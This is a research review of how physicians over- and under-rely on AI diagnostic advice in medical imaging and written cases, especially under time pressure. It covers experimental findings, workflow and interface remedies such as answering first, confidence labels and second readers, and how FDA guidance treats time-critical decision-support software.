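In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries looked for bleeding in the brain on 50 head CT scans. They read each scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with a prediction plus marks on the image. Rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) harmed their performance more than following wrong advice, and was associated with high uncertainty.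 The marks reduced under-reliance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

One likely reason is that people using an accurate AI have far more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. In the language-model experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the two reliance rates were almost identical, but the model was usually right when physicians disagreed with it. As a result, physicians failed to adopt the model's right answer in 61 cases and gave up their own right answer for its wrong one in only 17.

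As the AI improves, under-reliance will account for a growing share of mistakes, even if physicians' willingness to accept advice stays the same. A hospital that worries only about over-reliance could therefore overlook most of the errors that a good tool might have prevented. The less common of the two errors may still do patients more harm.

### Giving the AI the wrong weight

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, seeing the AI's predictions brought radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The AI was more accurate than roughly two-thirds of the radiologists, yet their average accuracy did not improve.

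The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with AI when its prediction was close to 0% or 100%, and worse when it was in the middle. They also did better with AI when they had been unsure, but worse when they had been almost certain that a finding was absent. For example, a radiologist might correctly put the chance of pneumonia at 5%, see an AI prediction of 45%, and raise the estimate to 20%. The patient may then have a follow-up test that the radiologist would not otherwise have recommended.

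Treating the AI as an independent second opinion causes a different mistake, which is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose half the patients in a group have pneumonia, and a shadow on one patient's X-ray leads a radiologist to put the chance at 70%. The AI's estimate is also 70%. If that estimate is based on something else in the X-ray, the two opinions together justify an estimate of about 84%. If it is based on the same shadow, the estimate should stay at 70%. The radiologist usually can't tell which is the case, however long they look at the X-ray.

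The Danish physicians made this mistake even when they had the information to avoid it. In some cases, they saw both a dipstick result and an AI result, after learning that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. They changed their estimates almost as much as physicians who had learned that the two results were independent.

A lack of effort does not seem to explain these errors either. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, and it made no significant difference. In the revised version of their paper, they conclude that unless radiologists can learn to weigh the AI's predictions correctly, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist using AI.

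*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, argues that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do. Sánchez therefore argues that research does not support the idea that these errors come from quick intuition and that slower thinking would correct them. The hope that time will improve reliance rests partly on this idea. A physician who doesn't know what a small haemorrhage looks like may fail to recognise one even after five minutes.

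### Having time and using it

Physicians can also have time to check the AI's advice but not use that time. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists took about 158 seconds per case with only the X-ray and about 7 seconds longer when they also saw the AI's predictions. The AI gave probabilities for 14 conditions and one overall prediction, so the added time was less than half a second for each. The radiologists may have taken some time from their own reading to consider the predictions, but they did not add a long check.

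The way a tool displays its advice affects how long people think about it. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, physicians spent less time considering the advice when the AI drew a box on the X-ray, and they agreed with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. A box shows where to look, but it can also make a diagnosis seem more convincing, because there is usually something inside the box, even if the AI has misidentified it.

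With AI, radiologists may also spend the same total time but look at different parts of the image. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study led by Jessie Gommers, in which radiologists with AI looked longer at the areas the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports that the 12 radiologists' reading time did not change with AI, and that they became slightly better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without.

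This shift in attention toward the AI's marks is useful when the AI has marked the cancer, but otherwise the radiologist spends the available time on the wrong part of the image. Giving radiologists another 20 seconds per mammogram would not necessarily change this, because they might spend those seconds looking at the marks again.

Physicians can also check a model's answer and still be misled. Chanda and colleagues required physicians to rate whether each source the model cited supported its answer before they could give a final answer of their own. Physicians who started with the right answer usually abandoned it when a source seemed to them to support the model's wrong one. No source could really have supported a wrong answer, so these physicians had drawn the wrong conclusion from the check. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like evidence even when it doesn't answer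 the question.

The physicians may have had less time for this than it seems. The researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or roughly 75 to 113 seconds each. In that time, a physician had to read the question, answer it, read and rate up to five passages, and answer again. With more time, some might have noticed that a passage was irrelevant. The experiment can't show whether this is so, because everyone followed the same procedure.

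Extra time therefore helps only if a physician spends it on a check that can expose the error, and then interprets the result correctly.

### Why the results differ

Differences in experimental design partly explain why radiologists in one experiment followed wrong advice most of the time, while dermatologists in another rejected right advice most of the time.

| Experiment | Source of the advice | Share of advice that was wrong | Physician's own answer | Most visible error |
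|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI | 30%, after ten correct cases | Not recorded separately | Over-reliance |
| Taib and colleagues | Commercial AI | 47% | Six weeks before the advice | Over-reliance |
| Küper | Simulated AI | 21% | Just before the advice | Under-reliance |
| Chanda and colleagues | Language model | About 13% | Just before the advice | Both |

(The figure for the language model is an estimate from its accuracy on the questions that three physicians rated.)

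One difference between the studies is whether physicians commit to an answer before they see the advice. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment had just marked their answer on a slider and may have been reluctant to move it, like the laboratory volunteers who stuck to their first answers. A radiologist who sees a suggested grade along with the mammogram has no earlier answer to defend. But Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray and still gave them too little weight, so answering first can't be the only reason physicians underweight advice.

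The studies also measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, which mainly detects over-reliance. An experiment that records first answers can measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, and is more likely to reveal under-reliance if the AI is usually right.

Simulated mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Küper's experiment assigned the AI's errors at random, so the AI sometimes misjudged lesions that any dermatologist would recognise. A real tool probably makes more of its mistakes on images that also confuse physicians, which would lower relative self-reliance. The commercial tool in the mammography study did not entirely fit this expectation, because readers working alone found most of the cancers it missed.

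People's first experiences with an AI may also affect how much they rely on it. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the AI made ten correct suggestions before its first mistake, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The dermatologists in Küper's study could receive wrong advice on the first lesion. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. But physicians have to notice a mistake to become sceptical, and the dermatologists did not learn which recommendations had been wrong until they had finished.

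Expertise often makes physicians harder to mislead. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of blood vessels in the brain, including some scans that the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With only nine readers, one unusually confident person could account for much of the difference between the groups.

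In Küper's experiment, too, more experienced dermatologists were better at keeping their correct answers, but they also accepted good advice less often. They were no more accurate than their junior colleagues, with or without the AI, so they had no better reason to trust themselves over it.

Inexperience doesn't always lead to deference either. The participants in Gaube and colleagues' brain-haemorrhage study were 28.5 years old on average, and under-reliance still did more harm than over-reliance. Someone who can't interpret a scan also can't tell whether the AI has interpreted it correctly, so being uncertain may not make them more willing to take its advice.

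### A new tool and a familiar one

Most of these physicians used an unfamiliar tool for a few hours at most. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) acknowledges that its breast-screening readers had plenty of experience with mammograms but little with AI. How physicians behave in such a session may be a poor guide to how they behave after a year with the tool.

Wang and Baiocchi call the difference AI makes on first use the immediate effect, and the further difference that comes with repeated use the habituation effect. Together they make up the global effect, which is what a hospital gets if it adopts the tool for good:

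global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose an AI raises radiologists' accuracy by 6 percentage points on the first day, when they check every mark. After six months of mostly correct marks, they check less and lose 4 of those points. The AI then improves their accuracy by only 2 points, but an experiment lasting one afternoon would have found 6. The benefit could also grow over time if radiologists who ignored the tool at first learn which of its marks are reliable.

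The effect of ample time may depend on how long a physician has used a tool. A physician trying out a new tool has a reason to spend spare time checking it, but after months without finding a mistake, may spend that time on something else. According to Hall, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

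Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect as the difference in performance between people who lose access to AI after using it and people who never had it. This matters for over-reliance because a physician whose own reading skills have deteriorated is less able to catch the AI's mistakes, even with ample time.

Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects by assigning some physicians to use AI throughout a trial, others never to use it, and the rest to start or stop at different times. Randomly switching AI on and off from one patient to the next works less well, because earlier cases with AI may have changed a physician's habits by the time they read a case without it. The comparison is then no longer between AI and ordinary practice.

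Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order in which radiologists worked with and without AI affected their accuracy, although the radiologists became faster as they got used to the software. But most of them read only 50 or 60 cases, which a busy radiologist can read in a day. Sánchez concludes that the wider research has not established how much harm relying on AI does or how long it lasts.

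### What is missing without a hurried group

Ample time is not enough to make reliance appropriate if physicians without a deadline still accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Something other than a deadline must then be causing at least some of their errors. The results from radiologists, dermatologists and primary care physicians all show errors of this kind, although the piece rates and short sessions make it debatable how ample the time was.

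An experiment that tests physicians only without a deadline can't show whether more time helps, because it doesn't measure how they would do when hurried. Suppose physicians in such an experiment keep 65% of their right answers after wrong advice. If hurried physicians would keep only 40%, more time prevents a large share of the over-reliance. If they would also keep 65%, time makes no difference. Hurried physicians might even keep 75%, because they don't stop to read the AI's persuasive but mistaken explanation, and then more time would increase over-reliance.

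Comparing one team's unhurried physicians with another team's hurried ones can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Without any deadline, relative self-reliance was 86% among Küper's dermatologists and 65% among Chanda and colleagues' physicians, who also worked in dermatology. Differences in the tools, questions and scoring produced that 21-point gap. If a third team set a deadline and found 50%, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the deadline.

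Answering this question would require the same physicians, or randomly assigned groups, to use the same tool with different amounts of time. Only the pathology experiment with the 10-second countdown has done this with physicians and an image-reading AI, and its reported results do not include the two reliance rates. In the laboratory, people with more time sometimes used the extra time to overrule an aid that was right.

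Researchers would also need to record how long the unhurried physicians took and what they did with the time. If these physicians finished as quickly as the hurried group, the experiment would not have tested the effect of taking longer. If they took twice as long but spent the time looking at the AI's marks, a lack of improvement would not prove that checking is useless.

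## Which changes to software and work schedules help?

Extra time alone does not make physicians rely on AI appropriately, so hospitals could also change when the advice appears, what appears with it, or how much work a physician must fit into a shift. Researchers have tested several such changes, but rarely on people who were short of time, and many of the changes take time themselves.

### Reading first, then looking at the AI

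The software can hide its finding until the physician has recorded an answer. In the laboratory, this made over-reliance rise less under a time limit, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with 19 veterinary radiologists. With no time limit, the radiologists decided which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing it.

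| Measure | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

(Clear findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.)

Radiologists who answered first seem to have been slightly harder to mislead and slightly less willing to accept good advice, though the differences in accuracy are too small to be sure of with 19 people.

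The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 5% of the time, which was probably too seldom. Their final answers were wrong on about 10% of findings, the AI was wrong on 6%, and the two disagreed on 11%. When two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one is right, so the AI must have been right and the radiologists wrong on about 7.5% of findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%. The AI was therefore right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained.

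Fogliato and colleagues compare reopening a finished reading to returning to a task after an interruption, which takes effort. A radiologist with a queue of patients would have even less reason to make that effort, so a workflow that requires it could increase under-reliance on AI when time is short.

Recording an answer first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individual averages ranged from about one minute to over six, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 20 seconds.

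The order also mattered less for serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, 67% of radiologists' answers agreed with it if they saw the AI first and 65% if they saw it second. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may already look carefully at anything life-threatening, so making them answer before they see the AI may add little where mistakes are most dangerous.

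Showing the AI's opinion first doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 clinicians and a language model. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. In both orders, the AI also wrote a synthesis of the two opinions, which may have made disagreements easier to resolve than a list of flags would. These averages don't show how clinicians responded when the AI was wrong.

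### Making people think before they accept

Answering first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision to make the person think. Medicine used such steps before AI, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a team stops to reconsider.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 online volunteers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation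 immediately.

| Measure | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, the averages imply that accuracy was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with the forcing designs. The volunteers who used the forcing designs therefore seem to have rejected more of the AI's advice, both good and bad. Even so, they did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong.

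The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, but they would add very different amounts of time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 X-rays adds up to 50 minutes, and each wait is nearly as long as the 36 seconds that clinicians spent on a whole X-ray in the breathing-tube study. A button adds almost no time, though a hurried physician might never press it.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs, participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chooses software by asking physicians what they prefer could therefore end up with the design that misleads them most.

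The benefit also varied between people. Among participants who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got both the ingredient and the replacement right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Nobody in this experiment was short of time, and later clinical evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that forcing steps may have less effect on tasks that already require deliberate thought, such as their alien puzzles. If so, these steps might help more with images that physicians judge at a glance than with complicated treatment decisions.

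### More time for doubtful cases

If a radiologist can't spend longer on every image, it may help to spend longer on the ones the AI is most likely to get wrong. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for dividing a fixed amount of time this way, based on the AI's confidence in each case.

The researchers first tested whether extra time helps people resist wrong advice. They asked 47 online volunteers to predict whether students would pass a course, with help from an AI they were told was 85% accurate. The volunteers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, creating mistakes that the volunteers had the knowledge to spot. The volunteers rejected 48% of these mistakes when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

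This is some of the clearest evidence that time can reduce over-reliance, but it may not apply to mistakes an AI makes on its own. The AI was wrong in 7 of the 28 cases that the researchers had not altered. Volunteers disagreed with it in only about 10% of those 28 cases, however long they had, so they must have followed it in at least 60% of the cases it got wrong. Extra time only helped them use what they already knew.

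Rastogi and colleagues then divided cases into two groups, doubtful ones where the AI's confidence is low and confident ones where it is high. The time must satisfy

(seconds per doubtful case × share doubtful) + (seconds per confident case × share confident) = average seconds available

Under their assumptions, the best plan is to give each case where the AI's confidence is high the minimum time allowed and divide the remaining time among the low-confidence cases. Suppose a radiologist has 60 minutes for 100 X-rays, an average of 36 seconds each. The AI's confidence is low for 20 of them, and the department requires at least 25 seconds per image. The 80 high-confidence cases take 2,000 of the 3,600 seconds, which leaves 1,600 seconds, or 80 for each low-confidence case.

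| Minutes for 100 X-rays | Doubtful X-rays | Seconds per confident X-ray | Seconds per doubtful X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 25 | 80 |
| 60 | 40 | 25 | 52.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 25 | 50 |

If the radiologist loses 10 minutes, or 17% of the total time, the time for each doubtful X-ray falls by 38%, from 80 seconds to 50, because the confident cases already get the minimum time. The plan therefore uses scarce time well but does not protect the doubtful cases from further cuts.

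The plan is best only if more time improves decisions when the AI's confidence is low but not when it is high. The second assumption makes sense if people mainly use the extra time to overrule an AI that is right. It fails if the AI is wrong with high confidence. For example, some deliberately biased models rated heart failure as highly likely in every patient with obesity, and a radiologist following the plan would spend the least time on those patients.

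In a second experiment, with 479 volunteers, one group had 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for cases where it was high, and saw a label giving the confidence level. A second group had the same time limits without the label. A third had 17.5 seconds for every case, a fourth had 10 or 25 seconds at random, and a fifth had no AI. Overall accuracy was 61% to 62% in every group.

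In doubtful cases where the AI was wrong, volunteers who followed the plan and saw the label were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who followed the plan without the label and about 36% in the other two groups with AI. Volunteers without AI were right 61.8% of the time, so the wrong advice still lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points even with the plan and the label.

No group saw the confidence label while having the same time for every case, so the label alone could have produced the improvement. Without the label, giving people more time only for the AI's weakest predictions seems to have made them trust the AI less. They agreed with it in 84% of the cases where it was confident, against 88% in the group with equal time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that this schedule made the AI look worse than it was.

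This remedy has had the most direct test under limited time, although it is unclear how hurried the volunteers felt. In the first experiment, 15 of the 47 said they often used all the time they had. None of them were physicians, and the task had no images.

### Showing uncertainty or withholding advice

A label such as "low confidence" is quick to read, so it could help even a busy physician. Many mammogram tools give a score for how likely cancer is, but don't show how reliable the score is for that image.

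*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that sorts an AI's predictions into three zones. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist in Boston, and her colleagues presented it at the radiology meeting that ended on December 3, 2026. Positive predictions are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and negative predictions are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the "uncertain" zone, radiologists should rely on their own judgement.

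| Measure | No AI | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (sensitivity) | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| Negative readings that were correct | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The gain in sensitivity is large, but there are reasons for caution. Without AI, a third of the mammograms that readers called negative came from women with cancer. The test set must therefore have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and readers could have been more willing than usual to recall women. The area under the curve, an overall measure of how well readers tell cancers from normal images, also did not differ significantly, so readers may have found some of the extra cancers because they were readier to call an image suspicious. Bahl called for larger reader studies and for tests in varied screening populations. Hall reports neither reading times nor a time limit.

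Other experiments on showing the AI's confidence have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants followed the AI more selectively when they could see its confidence, while those given reflective questions still tended to follow it when it was wrong. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, volunteers who saw a percentage whenever the AI was unsure did not differ significantly from those who saw only an explanation. A physician may find an instruction such as "use your own judgement" easier to act on than a figure such as 62%.

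*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI evaluated six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

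Because the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't separate their effects. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to catch. If a rare disease misleads all four models, the traffic light will be green on a wrong answer, giving a hurried physician even less reason to check it. The trial varied the ratings but not how much time physicians had.

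Software can go further and withhold doubtful advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The participants did better when they saw recommendations only on cases where the AI was more likely than they were to be right. Physicians can't be misled by advice they don't see, and they don't spend time reading it.

Withholding some of the AI's advice may make people trust the rest more. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, some participants got advice with only some of the puzzles. Without a time limit, they over-relied on the advice shown with a puzzle more than participants who got advice with every puzzle. This difference disappeared under a time limit, apparently because the limit had already raised over-reliance. A physician might also take a missing recommendation as a sign that nothing is wrong, so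 the screen should show that the AI has no reliable answer.

A hospital could also let the AI decide alone when it is confident and give the remaining images to radiologists. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that Dutch researchers applied this strategy to records of over 40,000 breast-screening examinations. The strategy would have reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection.

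Physicians wouldn't see the images that the AI decides, so they couldn't rely on it too much or too little, and the safety of those patients would depend entirely on the AI. The calculation used past examinations, so it doesn't show how radiologists would behave once all their cases were doubtful, or whether they would get to keep the time they saved.

### Adapting the help to the person

Some people in the alien experiments over-relied on the AI much more than others, and did so throughout the session. Swaroop and colleagues suggest making people answer before they see the AI's advice only if they tend to over-rely and the case is hard. On easy puzzles, people who over-relied were faster and about as accurate when they saw the advice immediately. People who relied on the AI less did not benefit significantly from answering first, so slowing everyone down would waste the time of those who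 already use the advice well.

This is an exploratory analysis of puzzles that volunteers solved under a time limit. The researchers did not build and test a system that adapted to each person. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) studies a related approach, where software adapts to how much a user trusts the AI. One of its tasks is diagnosis with an AI that is right 71% of the time.

Physicians who over-rely on AI would be much harder to identify than volunteers who do. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, 40% of the advice was wrong or second-best, so someone who spent 41 seconds on each puzzle would have seen about six pieces of poor advice in ten minutes. If a hospital's tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a radiologist would need to read about 400 images to see 20 wrong answers. The hospital would then need the radiologist's first opinion and a confirmed diagnosis for each of them.

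Hospitals could instead mix test images with known answers into the ordinary work, but these would take up reading time too. And a radiologist who over-relies on one tool might not over-rely on another, or might do so only at the end of a long shift.

### Twenty hours of training

Training takes time away from patients, but not during a busy shift, and physicians who know how AI fails might check its answers more efficiently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

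Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss occurred in the three cases with errors, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

Wrong advice still misled these physicians after twenty hours of training. Every physician in the trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The trial also didn't vary the time available. An average of 12.5 minutes per case is far more than most physicians spend on an X-ray, which suggests that wrong advice can mislead physicians even when they aren't severely rushed.

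The recommendations concerned written cases, and spotting a mistake in written reasoning may require different skills from spotting a badly marked carina on an X-ray. Physicians who use an image-reading tool might benefit more from seeing examples of that tool's errors, such as the kinds of X-ray on which it tends to mark the wrong structure. Medical schools have also begun to teach the subject. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with practice using a chatbot, and notes that there has been little evaluation of automation bias at this stage of training.

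### Lighter workloads and second readers

A hospital could also reduce time pressure by limiting how many images a radiologist reads in a shift, or by having a colleague answer the phone for part of the day. No trial appears to have tested whether either change affects how physicians rely on AI. The case for them rests on evidence that radiologists miss more when they read at double speed, and on experiments, such as one by Rastogi and colleagues, in which volunteers with more time rejected more planted mistakes.

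*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) may have the closest field data. It examines how 148 radiologists used AI alerts for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It reports how often they agreed with the AI on each shift, whether they moved the cursor over a prediction to view it, and how often they had opened a scan before the alert arrived.

Such data can show whether radiologists look at the AI less on busy shifts. But night and day shifts also differ in patients, staffing and tiredness, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of workload. Agreement with the AI also doesn't show whether it changed a radiologist's mind.

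If a hospital does set a limit, it should probably count expected minutes of work instead of images, because images with AI marks take longer. In the earlier example of a radiologist with 100 minutes, the right limit would be 120 X-rays on a day when 10% had marks and 111 on a day when 30% did.

A second reader can catch cases in which the AI has misled the first, but this works best if the second reader hasn't seen the same advice. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, readers in the British eye-tracking study found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Suppose a clinic recalls a woman if either of two readers sees the cancer, and the readers miss cancers independently. Two readers with the AI would then miss 37% of these cancers (0.61 × 0.61), whereas one reader with it and one without would miss 18% (0.61 × 0.29).

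Real readers would do worse than this in both arrangements, because a cancer that one person overlooks is often hard for the next person to see. A second reading also roughly doubles the work, so a department short of radiologists could do it only for selected images, such as those on which the AI is unsure or disagrees with the first reader. If the AI confidently missed a cancer and the first reader then missed it too, the image would not get a second reading.

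### What a hurried physician will still do

Waiting 30 seconds, writing down a first answer and arranging a second reading all leave less time for the next patient. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) points out that having clinicians analyse a case independently, or delaying the AI's findings, reduces the efficiency AI could offer. A department that bought a tool to shorten its queue has a reason to drop these steps when the queue grows.

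Physicians can also get around such steps without switching them off. In Fogliato and colleagues' software, every finding started as "no", and a button revealed the AI's output. A radiologist in a hurry could press the button immediately and copy the AI's answers. The record would then show a first reading that never took place, so any rate of reliance calculated from it would be meaningless.

During a busy shift, physicians are more likely to stick with changes that make checking faster, because these don't take extra time. For example, a tool that measures breathing tubes could show an enlarged view of the spot it has marked as the carina. Suppose that, in the model of checking from the section on why time might matter, this cuts the average time needed to find an error from 30 seconds to 15.

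| Seconds spent checking | Errors found, 30-second average | Errors found, 15-second average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% | 86% |
| 15 | 39% | 63% |
| 5 | 15% | 28% |

Halving the time needed to find an error has the same effect as doubling the time a physician has for checking. The benefit shrinks as physicians become more hurried, but disappears only if they skip the check completely. This is consistent with the maze experiments, in which easier checks reduced over-reliance.

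Software could also speed up checks by letting physicians review the AI's work in steps. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were better able to verify an AI's data analysis when the software split it into smaller, editable steps. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* proposes that diagnostic software provide evidence for each step of a physician's usual routine. For a chest X-ray, that routine begins by checking whether the patient was rotated, how deeply they had breathed in, and whether the exposure was right. A physician could then see which step the AI got wrong, though reading evidence for every step would take time.

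No experiment has yet compared faster checks with slower workflows among physicians under time pressure. Faster checks are easiest to build for findings the AI has marked. If the AI misses a small pneumothorax, there is no mark to enlarge, and the physician still has to search the whole image.

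## How do regulators treat AI advice for urgent decisions?

The law sets what a company must do before it sells a diagnostic AI tool and who must supervise the tool, while hospitals can choose how it displays its findings and how many images a radiologist reads in a shift. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers urgency when it decides whether software is a medical device. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias but does not specify how much time a physician should have.

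### When advice counts as a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act, which the US Congress passed in 2016, exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. In its guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains the four criteria that such software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
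2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that analyzes images fails the first criterion regardless of how much time the physician has. The software that measures the position of a breathing tube is therefore a device in both routine and emergency care.

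The FDA considers urgency when deciding whether software that works from written information, such as a radiologist's report, is a device. One of its examples is a program that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a patient with a possible stroke should go to a major stroke centre. The program doesn't analyse the scan itself, but the FDA still considers it a device, partly because a clinician making such a time-critical decision is, in the agency's view, unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice.

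Software regulated as a medical device can still be used in emergency care, but it is subject to FDA oversight, which can include a review before the company may sell it. In effect, the FDA examines the tool in advance because the physician may be unable to check its advice at the bedside. The review can show how often the tool makes mistakes, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

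### The same records, a shorter deadline

Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for a program that predicts a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program uses the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA intends to oversee it as a device.

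The previous guidance, from September 2022, would have treated both programs as devices. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), the FDA then counted any risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which failed the third criterion.

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Measures a breathing tube on an X-ray | Device | Device |
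| Predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Predicts a future cardiovascular event, with no urgent decision | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows the guidelines behind them | Not a device | Not a device |

In 2022, time-critical software failed the third criterion because, in the FDA's view, it directed physicians instead of supporting them. It failed the fourth because the FDA thought physicians would have no time to review its advice. The agency also warned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer than when it gives a list of options.

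The 2026 guidance omits that warning. Under it, the FDA also does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA now discusses time-critical decisions mainly under the fourth criterion. Its first revision, on January 6, 2026, still mentioned them under the third criterion, which an article in the National Law Review suggested might be an oversight. The FDA deleted that mention on January 29.

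Moving the rule did not exempt urgent software, because software has to meet all four criteria. But urgency now matters for programs like the cardiovascular one, though it didn't in 2022.

### Urgency and caseload

Both versions of the guidance state that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people don't have enough time to consider other information. The 2026 version cites one paper for this claim, which M. L. Cummings presented at an aeronautics conference in 2004. Later experiments had mixed results. Pathologists relied on AI slightly more under a countdown, while many trauma clinicians answered before the AI's advice appeared or kept their own answer.

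The FDA's rule doesn't depend on whether rushed physicians more often accept AI recommendations or ignore them, because a physician with ten seconds can't review the basis of a recommendation in either case.

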